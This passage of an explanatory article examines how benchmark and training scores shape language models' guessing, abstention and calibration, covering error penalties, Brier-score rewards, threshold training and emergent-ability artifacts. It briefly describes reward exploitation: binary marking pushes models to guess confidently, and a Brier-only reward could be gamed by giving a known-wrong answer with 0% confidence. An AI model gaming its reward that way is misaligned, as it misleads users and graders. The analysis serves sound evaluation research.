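On accuracy, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower the first time because it left questions unanswered, not because it could answer fewer correctly.

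Kalai and colleagues also checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader to score answers out of ten, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

### Charging for wrong answers

The old remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, answering earns $u-(1-u)L$ on average, which is above zero only when $u>L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the grader should therefore set

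$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at 75% as 2. The *Nature* version corrects it to 3.) Giving $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive. Some human exams have used penalties for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

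Multiplying every score by $1-t$ makes a right answer worth $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$. Apart from a term that depends only on whether the answer was right, the score is then the negative of the loss of a decision-maker whose cost proportion is $t$. A false alarm is a wrong answer, and a miss is a right answer that the model withheld. Ordinary accuracy gives no penalty for false alarms.

Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating the penalty for errors in the question. Otherwise, a model has to guess how much an error matters, and no single level of caution suits every grader. A model that knows the penalty can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors are heavily penalized.

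They tested the idea by asking whether a grader would adopt a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives results on SimpleQA without and with this check. The penalty in the last two columns is 1 point per error, and the models were told about it.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalised score | Penalised score with check |
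|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy and raises the penalised score for all four models. Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, not from announcing it. When the models were not told about the penalty, the check still raised the penalised score in every case, for example from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5. Announcing the penalty mainly improved the models' scores without the check. Grok 4's, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

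The announcement matters more when there is no penalty. When told to guess, the models scored 0.01 or 0.02 higher with the check than without it. The comparison slightly favors the check, because the second step here picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

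Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess". On the website ScienceAlert, Xing objects on commercial grounds that users want confident answers and that working out whether an answer is certain enough takes more computing. The check above, for example, runs the model three times per question. Xing's objections don't affect the arithmetic, but they are reasons a company might not act on it.

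### Do models follow a stated penalty?

A model can abstain more often without adjusting to the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two effects using 12 versions of four small open-weight models. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

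A model with fixed beliefs that followed the rule would never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. The models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. Moon also told the models the probability that their own answer was right and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037.

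Moon then had a program, instead of the models, decide whether to answer. The program recalibrated each model's probability that its answer was right and released the answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. It released 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The program clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 50% but barely, if at all, at 75%. When Moon fitted the recalibration on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set, the program did worse at 75% than abstaining every time.

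These results cover models of up to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested. Larger models do seem to respond to the threshold, though imprecisely. Moon reports that an earlier study found GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Models also have their own threshold when nobody states one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, is equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence is 38.6%. By the formula above, it behaves as though the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.63 points.

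### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Developers use right-or-wrong marks in training as well as in tests. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Many reasoning models have learned mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which creates the same incentive to guess as an exam marked the same way.

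In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence $q$ after each answer and changed the reward to

$$c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Chandak and colleagues score open-ended forecasts with the same formula, under which an honest confidence of $u$ earns $u^2$ on average. Since $u^2$ rises with $u$, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

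Both halves of the formula are necessary, because with the Brier term alone, a model could earn a perfect reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

Log loss would not work in place of the Brier term, although it is also strictly proper. An honest answer would score $u$ minus the entropy on average, which at $u=0.5$ is $0.5-0.69=-0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0, which is higher than the average score of any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Increasing the points for correctness would lower that threshold but never remove the problem, because near $u=0$ the entropy grows faster than any multiple of $u$.

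Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed to be certain of the answer. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
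|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model got 37% of the questions wrong, and its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37. These three figures match when a model states nearly 100% confidence on every question, so this model's confidence carried almost no information about which answers were right.

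The Brier term lowered accuracy by about one point and cut the calibration error to 0.03. Part of that gain is easy to get, since a model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% has a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model's score of 0.21 is only slightly better. On the six other sets, its calibration error was 0.21, which was the lowest of the four but still large.

Training on mathematics gave a similar result. Accuracy was 72.7% with the Brier term and 72.9% without it, but calibration error was 0.10 with it and 0.26 without it.

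The model also wrote out an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a confidence, which could have explained the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis, and its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term reached 0.09 even without any analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

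### Training on a stated threshold

Damani's reward has a close connection with the penalties of Kalai and colleagues. Take the rescaled score, $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, and suppose the model answers at every threshold below its confidence $q$. Adding up the score over all thresholds and doubling it gives

$$2\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt=2cq-q^2=c-(q-c)^2.$$

Training with the Brier term therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once, and someone else applies the threshold to the model's stated confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the threshold in the question and trains the model to make the decision itself.

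An earlier group had tried this and found that the threshold had no effect on the model. He et al. trace the failure to a routine step in the training algorithm, which samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half of the answers are right and half are wrong, a penalty of 1 gives rewards of 1 and −1, which this step leaves unchanged. A penalty of 9 gives rewards of 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so they also become 1 and −1. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare.

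He and colleagues dropped the division. Large penalties then dominated training and made it unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds. The scaling doesn't change when answering has a positive expected reward, because it multiplies the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor.

As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

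They also compared their method with that of Damani and colleagues, using the average rescaled score over ten thresholds. Damani's method scored higher on a 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), while theirs scored higher on a 30-billion-parameter model (0.188 against 0.146). Most of their method's lead on the larger model came from two sets of obscure factual questions, where both methods scored below zero and always abstaining would have scored higher.

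### When accuracy improves and log loss gets worse

Image classifiers are usually trained on log loss, which is strictly proper, but their probabilities can still get worse if developers judge the classifiers by accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, for example, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network to sort small pictures into 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27%, while its log loss on those pictures rose.

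By that stage a network classifies almost all of its training pictures correctly, and it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident. It then also becomes more confident in its mistakes on new pictures. A developer who keeps the version with the best accuracy therefore gets an overconfident network.

Guo and colleagues found that adjusting a single number, the temperature, could correct most of the miscalibration. They chose the temperature that gave the lowest log loss on a separate set of images. Changing the temperature spreads out or sharpens the probabilities without changing their order, so accuracy stayed the same.

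*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that the newest image networks at the time were among the best calibrated, and that calibration worsened less with network size than it had in earlier designs.

Moon found a similar pattern in language models during training on people's or programs' preferences between answers. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy changed by only half a point. When Moon fitted a separate temperature to each version, the calibration errors before and after this training were nearly equal. This suggests that the training made the probabilities more extreme without much changing the models' knowledge.

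### Absolute error and wrong labels

Absolute error has one advantage as a training loss when some of the training labels are wrong. With $k$ classes, the loss for label $j$ is $2(1-u_j)$, where $u_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the losses for all $k$ labels add up to $2(k-1)$, whatever the model predicts.

Suppose that a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong, with each wrong class equally likely. If $\ell$ is the loss under the true label, the expected loss under the noisy label is

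$$(1-\eta)\,\ell+\frac{\eta}{k-1}\big[2(k-1)-\ell\big]=2\eta+\Big(1-\frac{\eta k}{k-1}\Big)\ell.$$

Label noise adds a constant to the expected loss and scales down the rest. With ten classes and 40% of the labels wrong, the expected loss is $0.8+0.56\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is the expected loss with perfect labels, so the same model minimises both. This holds as long as the true class is still the most frequent label. Ghosh and colleagues proved the result in 2017 for any loss whose sum over the classes is constant. In their experiments, wrong labels reduced accuracy less for networks trained on absolute error than for networks trained on log loss.

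Log loss does not have a constant sum over the possible labels. With the same ten classes and 40% noise, it is lowest on average when the model gives 60% to the true class and about 4% to each of the others, which matches how often each noisy label occurs. The true class still gets the highest probability, so the noise would not reduce accuracy if data were unlimited. But real networks are trained on limited data and tend to memorise individual wrong labels.

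Absolute error is robust to label noise for the same reason that it rewards overconfidence. Suppose that annotators label a set of blurry photographs "wolf" 60% of the time and "husky" 40% of the time. Absolute error is lowest when the model predicts "wolf" with 100% probability. That prediction is correct if the "husky" labels were mistakes, but overconfident if 40% of the animals really were huskies. The loss is the same in both cases because the labels are the same.

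Training with absolute error can also be slow. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If the labelled class has probability $u$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its raw score has size $1-u$ under log loss and $2u(1-u)$ under absolute error. At $u=0.01$ these are 0.99 and 0.02. Under absolute error, a picture therefore has little effect on training when the network gives its label a low probability. This is useful if the label is wrong, but it also limits learning from difficult pictures with correct labels. At the start of training with 100 classes, nearly every picture has little effect for this reason.

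*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) found that absolute error did poorly on harder image sets. It proposed the compromise $(1-u^a)/a$, where $u$ is the probability given to the correct class. This loss approaches log loss as $a$ nears 0 and equals half the absolute error at $a=1$. It also rewards some overconfidence, since at $a=0.7$ the best report for someone who believes 70% on a two-way question is about 94%.

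### Training on one score to do well on another

It seems natural to train a program on the score that people will use to judge it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) tested this idea in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* AI assessors are programs that predict how well another AI system will do on a given case. Someone might use one to decide when to trust a model's estimate of a household's energy use.

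Researchers trained up to 255 versions of standard models on each of ten classification datasets and recorded each model's score on every test case. One assessor learned to predict the score of interest. Another learned to predict a different score, and a formula converted its predictions into the score of interest. They compared the two assessors by measuring how closely the order of each one's predictions matched the order of the real scores.

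On 8 of the 10 datasets, training the assessor on the logarithmic score and converting its predictions to the quadratic score gave a better ranking than training it on the quadratic score directly. (The quadratic score is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better.) The same approach gave a better ranking for the spherical score on 9 of 10. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score gives more weight to rare, confident mistakes, which the other scores don't penalise enough for the assessor to learn from. In a parallel test on ten datasets where the models predicted quantities, such as house prices, the best error to train on was an S-shaped one that flattens out for large misses, even when the target was absolute or squared error.

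The test checks only the order of the predictions, and a conversion that preserves order can still get their values wrong. Suppose a model gives the right class a probability of 90% half the time and 10% the other half. Its average logarithmic score is −1.20, which converts to a quadratic score of 0.02, but its true average quadratic score is 0.18. The finding also concerns programs that predict scores, so it doesn't show that a forecaster should train on something other than the score that matters.

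### Sudden jumps

Right-or-wrong marking can make steady progress look abrupt when the right answer becomes the most probable one, and also when answers are long. If an answer has $n$ tokens and the model independently gets each one right with probability $s$, the whole answer is right with probability $s^n$.

| Chance per token | 5-token answer right | 20-token answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 17% | 0.1% |
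| 0.80 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

A developer who watched only the last column would see almost no change up to 0.80, then a rapid rise. On a test of 100 questions, a model at 0.80 would have about a 31% chance of getting none right. Log loss has no such jump because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the loss for the whole answer is $n$ times the loss per token.

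*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that all-or-nothing measures can make gradual improvement look sudden. When GPT-3 models' arithmetic was marked by how many characters or tokens needed correcting, the sudden improvement became gradual. More than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, which check whether the answer exactly matches the right one and whether the right choice has the highest probability. In one multiple-choice example, replacing the second measure with the Brier score removed the jump.

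The main reply is that some jumps in accuracy also appear under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found such a jump in the Brier score on multiple-choice exams. The jump began when a model's log loss on ordinary text fell below a certain level, which was about the same for models of different sizes.

A jump can also matter to users even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. A line of code with 19 of its 20 tokens right may be useless, so a programmer is right to care about the last column of the table. But that column gives little warning of a coming jump. Going from 0.70 to 0.80 per token raises the success rate on 20-token answers by only about one percentage point, even though the model is then halfway to 0.90, where about one answer in eight is right.
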